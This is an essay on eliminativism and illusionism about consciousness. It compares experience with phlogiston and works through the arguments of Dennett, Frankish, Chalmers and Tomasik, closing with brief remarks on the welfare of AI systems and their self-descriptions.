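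Churchland thought experience was the easier case. He wrote that qualia, the felt qualities of experience, had been the main obstacle to materialism twenty years earlier but were already "dissolving" as an obstacle. He cited Paul Feyerabend and Richard Rorty, who had argued in the 1960s that science might displace talk of sensations.

Churchland thought that when people look inward, they apply learned concepts to what is going on inside them, so their reports are only as good as those concepts. Ancient stargazers, for example, were certain they could see the sphere of the heavens turning, though no such sphere exists. If people can be wrong in the same way about having beliefs, they might also be wrong about having pains.

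The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Dennett's 1978 example of patients on morphine who say that they are in terrible pain but don't find it unpleasant. Most people assume that pain is always awful and that nobody can be mistaken about being in pain, and these reports suggest that one of the two assumptions is wrong. Dennett suggested that the concept of pain is so defective that it picks out nothing real.

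### What the comparison requires

Ludwig (2013), in *Hysteria, race, and phlogiston*, noticed that people have compared all sorts of things to phlogiston, including the self, mental illness and human races. He thinks the comparison usually involves four assumptions:

1. An older theory says that an entity exists, and a newer theory contains nothing that we could identify with it.
2. The evidence supports the newer theory better.
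3. The older theory was wrong, and its word for the entity refers to nothing.
4. The older theory was an elaborate one, in which the entity seemed to explain something.

Sandy Island, which James Cook charted in 1774, meets the first three conditions. It stayed on maps until an expedition in 2012 confirmed that it was not there. But no theory had used the island to explain anything, so it is not much like phlogiston.

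Consciousness does not yet meet the first two conditions, because nobody has the completed neuroscience that would replace it. A chemist in 1750 who compared phlogiston to the crystal spheres would have been right, but would have had little reason to think so until someone proposed a better theory of burning.

Ludwig also shows that scientists can drop a term for good reasons without discovering that it refers to nothing. In the late nineteenth century, hysteria was one of the most prominent diagnoses in psychiatry. The French neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot described many varieties, including hysterical fever and tics. Hysteria took up 3.7% of the text in neurology textbooks from 1877 to 1900, but only 0.5% in those from 1950 to 2005. The third edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual replaced it with several narrower diagnoses, such as conversion disorder.

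Charcot's patients had real symptoms, and people still have them. Psychiatrists gave up the word "hysteria" because it covered conditions with different causes, and because doctors had used it to disparage women. Ludwig calls this elimination by redescription.

He places most real cases on a scale between redescription and the phlogiston model. Charcot was wrong to assume a single kind of cause, but he could have gone on describing and treating symptoms without that assumption. The phrenologists, who tried to discover people's characters from their skulls, were right that different parts of the brain do different things. But they also believed that those parts shape the skull, and without that belief there was no point in measuring skulls.

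On this scale, many uses of the word "consciousness" look closer to hysteria than to phlogiston. Anaesthetists use it to distinguish patients who can feel the surgery from those who cannot. They would still need that distinction if neuroscientists divided consciousness into five processes and renamed each one.

### Denying consciousness and dropping the word

Irvine and Sprevak (2018), in *Eliminativism about consciousness*, distinguish the claim that consciousness does not exist from the claim that scientists should stop talking about it. The comparison with phlogiston conflates these claims, but people can accept either without the other. Mach denied that atoms exist but wanted physicists to go on using them in calculations. The psychologist B. F. Skinner thought psychologists should leave inner states out of their explanations, but he did not deny that such states exist.

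Irvine and Sprevak also distinguish *phenomenal consciousness*, which is what an experience feels like, from *access consciousness*, a set of abilities such as reporting, remembering and planning. Someone eating a raspberry has phenomenal consciousness of its taste and uses access consciousness to say that it is sour.

The best argument for dropping the word comes from Irvine's work on how psychologists measure consciousness. Suppose an experimenter flashes a shape on a screen for a few hundredths of a second and then covers it with a pattern. A volunteer says she saw nothing, but when she has to guess whether the shape was a square or a circle, she is right far more often than chance. A psychologist who relies on her guesses will probably count her as conscious of the shape, while one who relies on her reports will not.

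Neither measure is clearly the right one. Guesses give stable results with little bias, but they may show only that the brain has processed the shape. Reports are closer to what people mean by consciousness, but the results change with the way the experimenter asks. Neuroscientists who rely on guesses tend to identify consciousness with early sensory activity, while those who rely on reports tend to identify it with later activity connected to attention. Irvine concludes that neuroscientists should say which task they used and stop asking which result shows "consciousness".

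Dumas wanted to drop the word "atom" for a similar reason, before chemists found out why their methods disagreed. Irvine's argument is a good reason to use more precise words for now, but it gives no reason to think that nothing lies behind the conflicting measurements, and Irvine does not claim otherwise.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to calling this view eliminativism, because a category can be useless to science and still have members. Weeds exist, for example, even though botanists have no use for the category "weed", which depends on what gardeners dislike.

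### Dennett's coffee tasters

The case for denying that something exists has to be different. Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, argues that there are no qualia, although he grants that people have conscious experiences and that those experiences have properties. He denies that they have the four special properties that philosophers have traditionally given to qualia:

- They are ineffable, so nobody can say exactly what they are like.
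- They are intrinsic, so they don't depend on how the person reacts or on anything else outside them.
- They are private, so nobody can compare one person's with another's.
- The person who has them knows them directly.

Dennett challenges the idea that we know our own experiences directly by imagining two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, who used to love their company's coffee and no longer do. Chase says the coffee tastes the same to him but his standards have risen. Sanborn says his standards are the same but the coffee now tastes different to him. Either could be wrong, because each is relying on his memory of how the coffee tasted years ago. If Chase cannot recognise a coffee in a blind tasting a few minutes after his first sip, we have good reason to doubt his comparison with how it tasted six years ago. So other people may have better evidence than Chase about whether the taste has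 changed for him.

He uses beer to argue against intrinsic qualities. An experienced drinker may say that nobody could like the taste of a first sip, and that beer tastes different now. If learning to enjoy beer changes its taste, then the taste depends partly on the drinker's reaction. If the taste stays the same, the drinker should be able to separate it from the enjoyment, but most people find they can't.

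Dennett thinks experiences are ineffable and private only in a practical sense. A bird book may describe an osprey's cry as a series of short, sharp whistles, but people who then hear one learn something the words left out. Irvine and Sprevak illustrate the point about privacy with two computer systems that learn to sort colours on their own. Each will respond to a slightly different range of blues, which makes their internal states hard to compare, but an engineer could find the difference.

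These are good arguments against the four properties, but it is less clear that they show there are no qualia. People once defined atoms as indivisible, and physicists who split them did not conclude that there are no atoms. The philosopher Michael Tye agrees that nothing has the traditional special properties but thinks it very hard to deny that there is something it is like to have an experience. Frankish calls qualia in this weaker sense "diet qualia".

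Dennett replies that the ordinary idea of qualia is too confused to rescue. He compares it with *élan vital*, the special force that some people thought living things contained. A biologist could call DNA "élan vital", but that would be a foolish choice of words.

### What Lara cannot tell

Irvine and Sprevak rebuild Dennett's argument so that it also applies to diet qualia. In their example, Lara wakes from brain surgery and things she remembers looking blue now look yellow. The surgeon may have changed her experiences or only her memories of how things used to look, and either change would seem the same to her.

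Even if brain scans showed that the surgeon altered only Lara's memory, her experience of colour might have changed too. The experience is probably unchanged if it occurs before the brain consults memory, but the operation could have changed it if it occurs afterwards. Irvine and Sprevak argue that a better scanner could not settle the order, because researchers would have to rely on Lara's reports to find out when the experience occurs, and her reports are what is in doubt. They conclude that if nothing can reveal which quale she has, then qualia make no detectable difference and we should stop believing in them.

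This is probably the best argument that qualia do not exist, but it has a gap, which they point out themselves. Someone looking at green grass, grey rock and blue sky can tell the three colours apart at once, without comparing any of them with yesterday's. So people seem to know something about their present experience even if Lara's problem has no solution.

The last step is doubtful as well. Chemists once could not settle the relative weight of an oxygen atom, but that was no reason to deny that oxygen atoms exist, and they later found effects that settled it. Irvine and Sprevak say that nothing similar could happen with qualia, but that is hard to know without an accepted theory of how the brain produces reports of experience.

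### Frankish's illusionism

Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, asks what we should do if someone seemed to move objects with their mind. We could accept the power as real and revise physics, accept it as real and look for an ordinary explanation such as magnetism, or suspect a trick and try to find out how the person does it. Frankish recommends the third approach to phenomenal properties, the felt qualities that experiences seem to have.

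Frankish believes that when someone looks at a tomato, their brain is in a complex physical state, which introspection simplifies and misrepresents. They seem to find a pure quality of redness in their experience, but the experience has no such quality. He calls the physical properties that introspection misrepresents in this way *quasi-phenomenal*.

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey compares this with an object that the psychologist Richard Gregory built. It is an awkward, open shape, but from exactly the right angle it looks like a solid triangle that could not exist in three dimensions. In the same way, brain activity may look unremarkable to a neuroscientist and still give the person whose brain it is the impression of something impossible.

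One of Frankish's arguments is that if we can fully explain why people believe in UFOs without mentioning any UFOs, we have a reason not to believe in them. Many people who think phenomenal properties are not physical also accept that brain processes fully explain why people talk about them. If so, people would have said the same things about their experience whether or not it had those properties. This is a serious problem for anyone who holds both views, but not for a materialist who thinks phenomenal properties are physical properties of the brain and help cause the talk.

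Frankish therefore also argues that when something resists physical explanation and shows up from only one point of view, the simplest explanation is that it is an illusion. Not every anomaly is an illusion, since physicists in 1903 could not explain why radium constantly gives off heat, yet the heat was real. Frankish can reply that anyone with a thermometer could check radium's heat, whereas nobody can check introspection from another point of view. In *Not Disillusioned* (2016), his reply to critics, he accepts that people have a powerful intuition that felt qualities are real, but says it is rational for now not to trust it.

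He also thinks materialists have no stable middle position, because if they remove everything about felt qualities that physics cannot accommodate, nothing is left for them to be realists about. Tartaglia, in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, agrees that phenomenal consciousness must be an illusion if physicalism is true, but he rejects physicalism.

Frankish dislikes the word "eliminativism" because it makes belief in phenomenal consciousness sound like a simple theoretical mistake. Fire never looked like escaping phlogiston to people who hadn't learned the theory, so a chemist who stopped believing in phlogiston had no lingering appearance to overcome. Illusionists, by contrast, expect experience to keep seeming to have felt qualities even to people who are sure it has none.

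Illusionists have to explain how a brain without felt qualities can produce such a convincing impression of them, which Frankish calls the illusion problem. Irvine and Sprevak regard this problem as unsolved, and report Jesse Prinz's worry that it may be as hard as explaining real felt qualities. If it is, illusionism will not make scientists' work any easier.

### When is something explained, and when is it eliminated?

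When chemists discovered that water is H₂O, nobody concluded that water doesn't exist. Biologists explained growth and heredity and still say that some things are alive, but they no longer believe in a vital force, just as chemists no longer believe in phlogiston. In 1995 Patricia Churchland herself made consciousness sound more like water. *Can Neurobiology Teach us Anything about Consciousness?* groups being conscious with walking and running, as abilities that neuroscientists do not yet fully understand, and a complete explanation of walking would not show that nobody walks.

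Whether a new theory explains an old entity or eliminates it depends largely on whether the theory includes something that does most of what people said the entity did. H₂O fills rivers, freezes in winter and puts out fires, as water does. Physicists changed their ideas about light a great deal, but electromagnetic radiation does what light does. Nothing in modern chemistry does what phlogiston was supposed to do.

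So the difference is mostly a matter of fact, though partly one of wording. We could redefine "contains phlogiston" to mean "can combine with oxygen", and then it would be true that lead loses its phlogiston when it becomes a calx. But we would have kept only Stahl's word, and he would still have been wrong that a substance escapes.

Other cases fall in between, where the new theory includes something that does about half of what people expected. Ludwig discusses philosophers who think no single theory of reference is correct. In their view, one person can truly say "beliefs exist" while another truly says "beliefs do not exist", because the two have different standards for what counts as a belief. People could then choose either description even if all the facts about the brain were settled.

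Quine suggested that there is no real difference between identifying pain with a state of the body and getting rid of pain in favour of that state. Rorty tried to say both that there are no sensations and that sensations are nothing but brain processes. William Lycan and George Pappas answered in 1972 that a philosopher has to choose between these claims, because if the word "sensation" refers to a brain process, then there are sensations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses their answer.

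Brian Tomasik, a writer on the ethics of suffering, takes a view close to Quine's. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* (2014), he says that explaining consciousness as a kind of processing and eliminating it are "substantively the same". He compares this to élan vital, where a person who says it is just the set of properties that make things alive and a person who says the idea is too vague to keep are both describing the same cells doing the same things.

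Tomasik also thinks that listing what happens in a brain leaves nothing out. When a fish suffocates on the deck of a boat, signals of harm spread through its brain, stress hormones enter its blood and it forms lasting memories. He holds that these processes are what we mean by its suffering, so adding "and it is conscious" would describe nothing more. He quotes David Chalmers, who rejects this kind of materialism but agrees that the difference between its eliminativist and functionalist versions is "terminological".

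Tomasik thinks the choice of words has practical effects, because it can change whom people feel sympathy for. Frankish (2024) discusses a similar worry, that people will take illusionists to be denying whatever gives consciousness its ethical value. By 2015 Tomasik was leaning towards saying outright that consciousness does not exist, because he found that people who merely "reduced" it often kept believing in something extra.

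But Chalmers's remark gives Tomasik less support than he needs. Chalmers was comparing two groups of materialists who already agree that consciousness is nothing beyond what the brain does, so they can disagree only about the word. Someone who believes that the fish feels pain over and above the processing in its brain disagrees with both groups about what exists, which is not a disagreement about words.

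The analogy with élan vital has a similar weakness, because it conflates life with the force that some people proposed to explain it. Biologists explained life and eliminated the vital force, and they could not correctly have said that they eliminated life and explained the force. Anyone who says that explaining consciousness is the same as eliminating it has to decide first whether consciousness is more like life or more like the vital force.

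## Whether experience is a posit or the thing to be explained

Chemists posited phlogiston to explain burning. Lavoisier's theory was better because it correctly explained more about burning, and chemists who gave up phlogiston still believed that wood turned to ash and gave out heat and light. If experience is like burning, in that it is the thing to be explained, neuroscientists cannot discard it as chemists discarded phlogiston.

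### Chalmers's reply

David Chalmers gave the best-known version of this reply in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995). He argues that biologists could drop the vital spirit because people had posited it only to explain what living things do. Once biologists could explain this without it, nobody had a reason to believe in it. Experience, he writes, is "not an explanatory posit but an explanandum in its own right", where an explanandum is a thing that needs explaining.

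Chalmers reaches this conclusion by separating what he calls the easy problems of consciousness from the hard one. The easy problems concern abilities, such as telling colours apart, focusing attention and reporting what one sees. To explain an ability, scientists have to find the mechanism that produces it. He thinks this may take a century or two, but the method is clear. The hard problem is why these abilities come with experience, such as the look of deep blue or the sound of middle C.

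If a biologist shows how DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on, anyone who objects that this doesn't explain how DNA is a gene has misunderstood the word "gene", which just means whatever does that job. Chalmers argues that a neuroscientist could show how the brain distinguishes red from green and produces reports about them without explaining why seeing red feels like anything, and that someone who still asks why has not misunderstood a word.

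He applies this to two theories of the time. Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed that consciousness depends on neurons that fire in step, 35 to 75 times a second. That might explain how the brain combines an object's colour with its shape, but not why anyone experiences the combination. Bernard Baars compared consciousness to a blackboard that many specialised processes in the brain can read. His theory might explain how information becomes available for speech and planning, but it also leaves experience unexplained. In the comparison with chemistry, the synchronised firing and the blackboard are the posits, and scientists could replace either and still have experience to explain.

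Chalmers goes on to conclude that experience is a basic feature of the world, like mass, and that special laws connect it with physical processes. People can accept his reply without accepting this conclusion. In *Reply to Mulhauser's Review of The Conscious Mind*, he points out that his starting assumption is about the problem, not its solution, and that many materialists share it. Just as burning turned out to be a chemical reaction, experience could turn out to be a brain process without ever having been a posit.

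### Life, heat and light

Dennett imagined a vitalist who complains that biologists have explained reproduction and growth but left out life itself. Patricia Churchland made a similar comparison with heat, and Paul Churchland with light. If such complaints are mistaken, perhaps Chalmers's is too.

In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* (1997), Chalmers replies that real vitalists did not argue as Dennett's vitalist does. They doubted that a merely physical system could reproduce or adapt to its surroundings, and their doubts faded when biologists showed how one could. They did not accept the mechanisms and then ask why life came with them. Chalmers cites no vitalists to support this, but people who draw the comparison ought to be able to find one who argued that way.

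Heat is a closer parallel. Physicists explained why hot metal expands and how warmth passes from one body to another, but reasonably left it to others to explain why a hot pan feels hot. Lavoisier likewise explained why a burning candle uses up air but not how a fire's warmth feels on the face. A theory of consciousness cannot leave out the feeling, because the feeling is its subject.

Chalmers sees no reason to believe that light also has a "luminescence" separate from both its behaviour and the way it looks. He agrees with his opponents that there is no reason to believe in a posit that explains nothing, but he denies that experience is such a posit.

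### What illusionists want to explain

People sometimes try to explain something that doesn't exist. The stargazers in Paul Churchland's example wanted to know why the heavens turn. When astronomers learned that the Earth turns instead, they still had to explain why the heavens seem to move. After other physicists showed that Blondlot's N-rays did not exist, the remaining question was why he thought he had detected them. So even if experience is not a posit, people may be wrong about what it is like.

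Illusionists make use of this possibility. Frankish says that the thing to be explained is what people call "conscious experience", and that it is an open question whether this has felt qualities or only seems to. He thinks that critics who accuse illusionists of denying the very thing they should explain are assuming that it has felt qualities. Illusionists propose to explain our judgements and reports instead, including the conviction that no textbook could tell a blind person what red looks like.

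Dennett challenged Chalmers to give independent evidence for "postulating" experience. Chalmers replied that nobody postulates it, and that physicists don't have non-spatial evidence for space either. He also said that in informal surveys, even at Dennett's own university, most people thought something more than abilities needs explaining. These surveys may put the burden of proof on Dennett, but they can't show who is right, since most people once believed the heavens turn. Chalmers admits that he can no more prove his premise than he can prove that he is conscious, and that disputes about it soon turn into "table-pounding".

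### Explaining why people find consciousness mysterious

Chalmers has also given illusionists one of their best arguments. He named the *meta-problem of consciousness*, which is the problem of explaining why people think that consciousness is hard to explain. The argument goes like this:

1. People judge and say that their experience has felt qualities that no physical theory captures.
2. These judgements and statements are events in brains and bodies, so a complete neuroscience could explain them without mentioning felt qualities.
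3. If we can explain why people believe something without supposing that it is true, their belief is no evidence for it.
4. So people's belief in felt qualities is no evidence that they have any.

In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik sketches how step 2 might work. He imagines a very simple brain whose visual part sends the other parts messages that there is a dog in a park, that the scene is bright and that the image appears unified. The part that controls speech then reports a unified image, although the system has not assembled one anywhere. Tomasik doesn't think real brains work like this in detail, but his example shows that a system can sincerely report something false about itself.

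Chalmers accepts step 2. In a passage from his 1996 book that Tomasik quotes, he says that scientists could explain even his own remarks about vivid purple experiences without mentioning experience. Chalmers also imagines a physically identical twin who makes all the same remarks but has no experience. He writes that the twin's belief in consciousness is "a monumental delusion". Tomasik asks how Chalmers can tell that he isn't the twin.

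Step 3, which Frankish also relied on in his comparison with UFOs, is more doubtful, because an explanation can include a thing without naming it. A physicist could explain why you believe there is a table in the room by describing atoms, reflected light and your eyes, without ever using the word "table". There is still a table, because those atoms make it up. Similarly, if pain is a brain process that helps to cause reports of pain, a neuroscientist who describes that process has described the pain. The UFO case is different, because someone who describes a faked photograph of a UFO has not described a UFO.

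So the argument is a bigger problem for Chalmers than for materialists. Frankish denies that materialists who believe in felt qualities have a stable position, but *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* describes one that some of them defend. On this view, people think about their experiences with special concepts, so the link between experience and the brain would puzzle them even if experience were entirely physical. Frankish agrees with Tartaglia that these concepts present experience as something no physical thing could be, and concludes that they misrepresent it.

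Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Inflate and Explode*, thinks that illusionists make their case too easy by building a dubious property into the idea of consciousness, such as being impossible to doubt or to reduce to anything else, and then showing that nothing has it. He seems right about ordinary speech. A tennis player who stops because her knee hurts is not claiming that pain is irreducible, so she would have nothing to take back if her pain turned out to be a brain process.

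Realists can also object that the argument gets the evidence wrong. Most people who believe in UFOs have only photographs and other people's word for them. A person with toothache seems to have the pain itself as evidence, as well as a belief about it. Illusionists answer that their theory predicts that people will say this, but realism predicts it too. If both theories make it equally likely, then by Bayes' theorem the fact that people say it supports neither theory over the other.

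The remaining consideration is simplicity. Tomasik (2013) argues that physics alone explains everything dualists say and do, "at half the price in complexity". A reader, Daniel Kokotajlo, objected that physics explains why a clump of atoms behaves as it does, and that Tomasik was assuming the clump is the person. Tomasik replied that he had meant what people say, write and do, and conceded that if the feeling is separate from all this, physics leaves something out. He then compared dualists to someone who insists that only Thor can explain the "real lightningness of lightning". But people seem to find something in pain beyond their reaction to it, while nobody seems to find anything in lightning beyond what it does and how it looks. Simplicity is a good reason to prefer one of two theories that explain the same facts, but Tomasik and the dualists disagree about what the facts are.

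### Can experience only seem to be there?

A straight stick looks bent when half of it is under water. People can be wrong about the stick because how it looks can differ from its actual shape. Pain doesn't seem to allow such a difference. If it seems to someone that they are in agony, that seeming is already agony, so an illusion of experience would itself be an experience.

Tomasik answers that an illusion requires only a false representation, such as a false belief. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" misrepresents the tank without feeling anything, and a more complicated system could misrepresent itself as having felt qualities. This reply shows that illusionism does not contradict itself. Someone who says "it seems that the shop is closed" is reporting what they are inclined to think, and illusionists can use "seems" in that sense.

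But this sense is probably not enough. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one look longer. Someone who has measured the lines believes they are equal, yet one still looks longer, so the look is not simply a belief. Irvine and Sprevak raise a similar difficulty about felt qualities, which seem to be there before we form any belief about them and to be our evidence for that belief.

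Frankish suggests that the brain may have inner senses that monitor its own activity and misrepresent it, as the eyes misrepresent the lines. That would explain why the illusion persists in people who don't believe it. The philosopher Katalin Balog asks where such a representation would get its content. People can think about Pegasus because they know about horses and wings, but if nothing has ever had a felt quality, it isn't clear what the idea of one could be made from. Frankish can reply that Gregory's object makes people see an impossible triangle although none exist. But an impossible triangle has familiar parts, such as edges and corners.

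Realists also face a problem if they say that seeming and being are the same. Dennett uses experiments in which viewers fail to notice a picture repeatedly changing colour, with a brief interruption at each change. Their visual systems must register the change at some level. If their experience changed too, it changed without seeming to. If it did not change until they noticed, then experience depends on what people judge, which is close to what illusionists believe.

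Realists would do better to admit that people can be wrong about their experience, especially when not attending to it, and to claim only that nobody is wrong about having a severe toothache. That claim is still more plausible than any argument against it so far. Lavoisier could explain burning when he asked chemists to give up phlogiston, whereas illusionists have yet to explain why experience seems to have felt qualities. Frankish grants that they can offer only "vague sketches" at present.

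### Consciousness and neurons as tools

An instrumentalist who treats every posit as a tool can predict that neuroscientists will find a better tool than talk of consciousness, but can't add that neurons are real and consciousness is not. Neurons are posits too, since nearly all of them are too small to see unaided and nobody can see the electrical signals that travel along them. For this instrumentalist, neurons and consciousness differ only in usefulness, and for many purposes consciousness is more useful. When a friend says that her head is splitting, anyone can guess that she will leave the concert early, but no neuroscientist could work that out from her neurons.

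Mach thought that "sodium" stands for a group of sensations. His theories therefore put sensations in order, so he could not also treat sensations as a device for ordering them. An instrumentalist whose data are experiences assumes that experience exists, and should say that sensations are real and neurons are labels, which is the opposite of what eliminativists believe.

An instrumentalist can avoid this by taking the data to be public events, such as the position of a needle, which a camera could record. Quine instead took the data to be the stimulation of nerve endings, but it is hard to base all theories on nerve endings and also regard nerves as a convenient fiction.

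Tartaglia makes a related objection to illusionism. Scientists built their picture of the physical world by relying on experience, so if experience is an illusion, they seem to have less reason to trust that picture. Frankish replies that a person can be right that there is a red postbox in front of them and wrong that seeing it has a reddish feel. Evolution has made our senses good at tracking things like how surfaces reflect light. This is a good reply, but it depends on believing what scientists say about surfaces, eyes and evolution, so illusionists who give it are realists about a good deal of science.

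### What the other positions imply

Constructive empiricists believe only a theory's claims about observable things, so they have to decide whether a toothache is observable. Van Fraassen counts a thing as observable if a person in the right position could perceive it unaided. A toothache meets this test if introspection counts as perceiving, although only one person is ever in the right position. If only the outer senses count, the toothache is unobservable, like the signals in the nerve. Even then, constructive empiricists would have no reason to deny the toothache, because their policy is to withhold belief about unobservable things.

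Structural realism helps Chalmers more. He says that people learn only about structure and function when they observe outside objects. If science reveals relations and not what things are like in themselves, we shouldn't expect physics to mention felt qualities even if they exist. Russell suggested that experience might show us what some things physicists describe are like from within. His suggestion doesn't follow from structural realism, though, and Ladyman's version, in which there is nothing to know beyond the world's structure, suits illusionists better.

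Experience has a structure too. Orange looks more like red than like blue, and Chalmers thinks an account of how the visual system sorts colours might explain such facts. But a person whose colour experiences were systematically exchanged might have experiences with the same structure as everyone else's. This resembles Newman's problem, because a description of relations alone doesn't settle which qualities stand in those relations.

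Hacking's test is whether people can use a thing to produce effects elsewhere. To study blood pressure, researchers ask volunteers to hold a hand in ice water, which hurts. The researchers seem to be using pain as a tool, just as Priestley seemed to be using phlogiston although the gas in his vessel was hydrogen. But the experiment requires only that ice water start a process that raises blood pressure and makes people want to take their hand out. An illusionist can agree that this process is real and deny that it has a felt quality. And if felt qualities have no physical effects, no experiment can use them, so Hacking's test gives an entity realist no reason to believe in them.

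The test of real patterns gives a clearer answer about pain as other people know it. Suppose someone records each day for 30 days whether a friend draws the curtains, takes tablets, cancels dinner and avoids noise. The record contains 120 yes-or-no facts, or 120 bits. If she does all four on days when she has a migraine and none on other days, 30 bits and a short rule are enough to reproduce the record, so her migraines are a real pattern in what she does. Adding that they have a felt quality, which changes none of her behaviour, only makes the description longer, so by this test the quality is dispensable.

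Her own diary would differ because it would list the pain itself. A shorter description of some data can drop many posits but not the data. In Dennett's example of the printed strip, we may replace the stripe rule with a better one, but the black and white cells stay where they are. Chalmers thinks experience is part of the data, like the cells, while illusionists think only the belief in felt qualities is. Dennett's test can't decide between them, because it starts from whatever data people give it.

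### Other people's experience

I can only infer your toothache, which I posit to explain why you are holding your jaw. The comparison with phlogiston therefore applies much better to other minds than to one's own. Chalmers accepts that researchers can't directly observe anyone's experience and have to rely on signs such as what people say. In his reply to Mulhauser, he adds that the facts about other people's consciousness remain undetermined even for an observer who understands what consciousness is.

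Experience still differs from phlogiston in that each of us seems to have an example of it, whereas phlogiston chemists never had an uncontroversial example of phlogiston. Other people have similar brains, with the same evolutionary history, and describe their pains in similar ways, so it would be strange if only one brain among billions produced experience. Having one apparent example gives each of us better reason to posit experience in other people than those chemists had to posit phlogiston.

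This reasoning weakens as brains become less like our own, so it is very strong for other people, fairly strong for other mammals and weaker for insects. It also assumes that we are right about our own felt qualities, so illusionists will not accept it as evidence that anyone has them. A general instrumentalist can still talk about other people's pain to predict their behaviour, but most of us want to relieve a friend's pain because it hurts her, not because the word "pain" helps us predict what she will do.

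### Can people act on suffering they can't define?

Tomasik holds that suffering matters a great deal, although he thinks it has no sharp boundary. He discusses a review by Sneddon and colleagues (2014), which lists signs of pain in different kinds of animal and concludes that many can probably experience something like pain. Tomasik objects to treating "Do insects feel pain?" as a question with a hidden yes-or-no answer. As with the suffocating fish, he thinks the responses to harm are part of what "pain" means. He accepts that some uncertainty remains, because the processes that matter most happen inside the brain and are hard to inspect.

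His critics answer that people can't set out to reduce something if they can't say objectively what it is. Two people may agree that there is no deeper fact about suffering and still disagree about which animals suffer. Tomasik and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, have broadly similar views of the mind, but Tomasik thinks that many animals suffer and Yudkowsky has argued that they are not conscious. If there is no fact about which of them is right, more evidence about animals might never settle their disagreement. The critics also worry that someone who thinks preventing suffering is all-important and decides for themselves what counts as suffering could justify almost anything.

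They have a more technical objection to the idea that suffering is a kind of computation. With a strange enough code, a person could interpret the movements of popcorn in a shaken bag as the steps of a program that simulates torture. If no interpretation is more correct than another, there is no fact about whether shaking the bag hurt anyone. But whoever invented the code would have to work out the program's steps first, so the popcorn would contribute nothing. This is a good reason to exclude popcorn, though it may not settle every case.

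Vague words often guide action well enough. "Cruelty" has no exact definition, yet there are clear cases, and laws against it prevent a lot of harm. Tomasik also asks why a sharp definition would help. If physicists discovered a particle of pain, people could still ask why it mattered more than the processes in a suffering animal's brain. He is right that a precise definition would not by itself settle what to care about, but his critics are right that his view gives little help with unfamiliar cases, where people most need guidance. For example, the choice between helping a thousand fish and a billion insects may depend entirely on where someone draws the line.

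People who share Tomasik's general outlook have applied it to the welfare of AI systems. They expect the search for a single measure of how conscious a system "really" is to fail, much as there is no single fact about whether viruses are alive. They recommend studying when and why AI systems begin to describe themselves as conscious. They also suggest that developers, at least for now, build systems that fit existing moral ideas, so that each is clearly either a tool or something like a person. They say none of this is a reason to care less about animals or digital minds. Realists about consciousness could also support research into AI systems' self-descriptions, because a system's claims to have feelings are poor evidence if it has only learned to repeat what people write about theirs.
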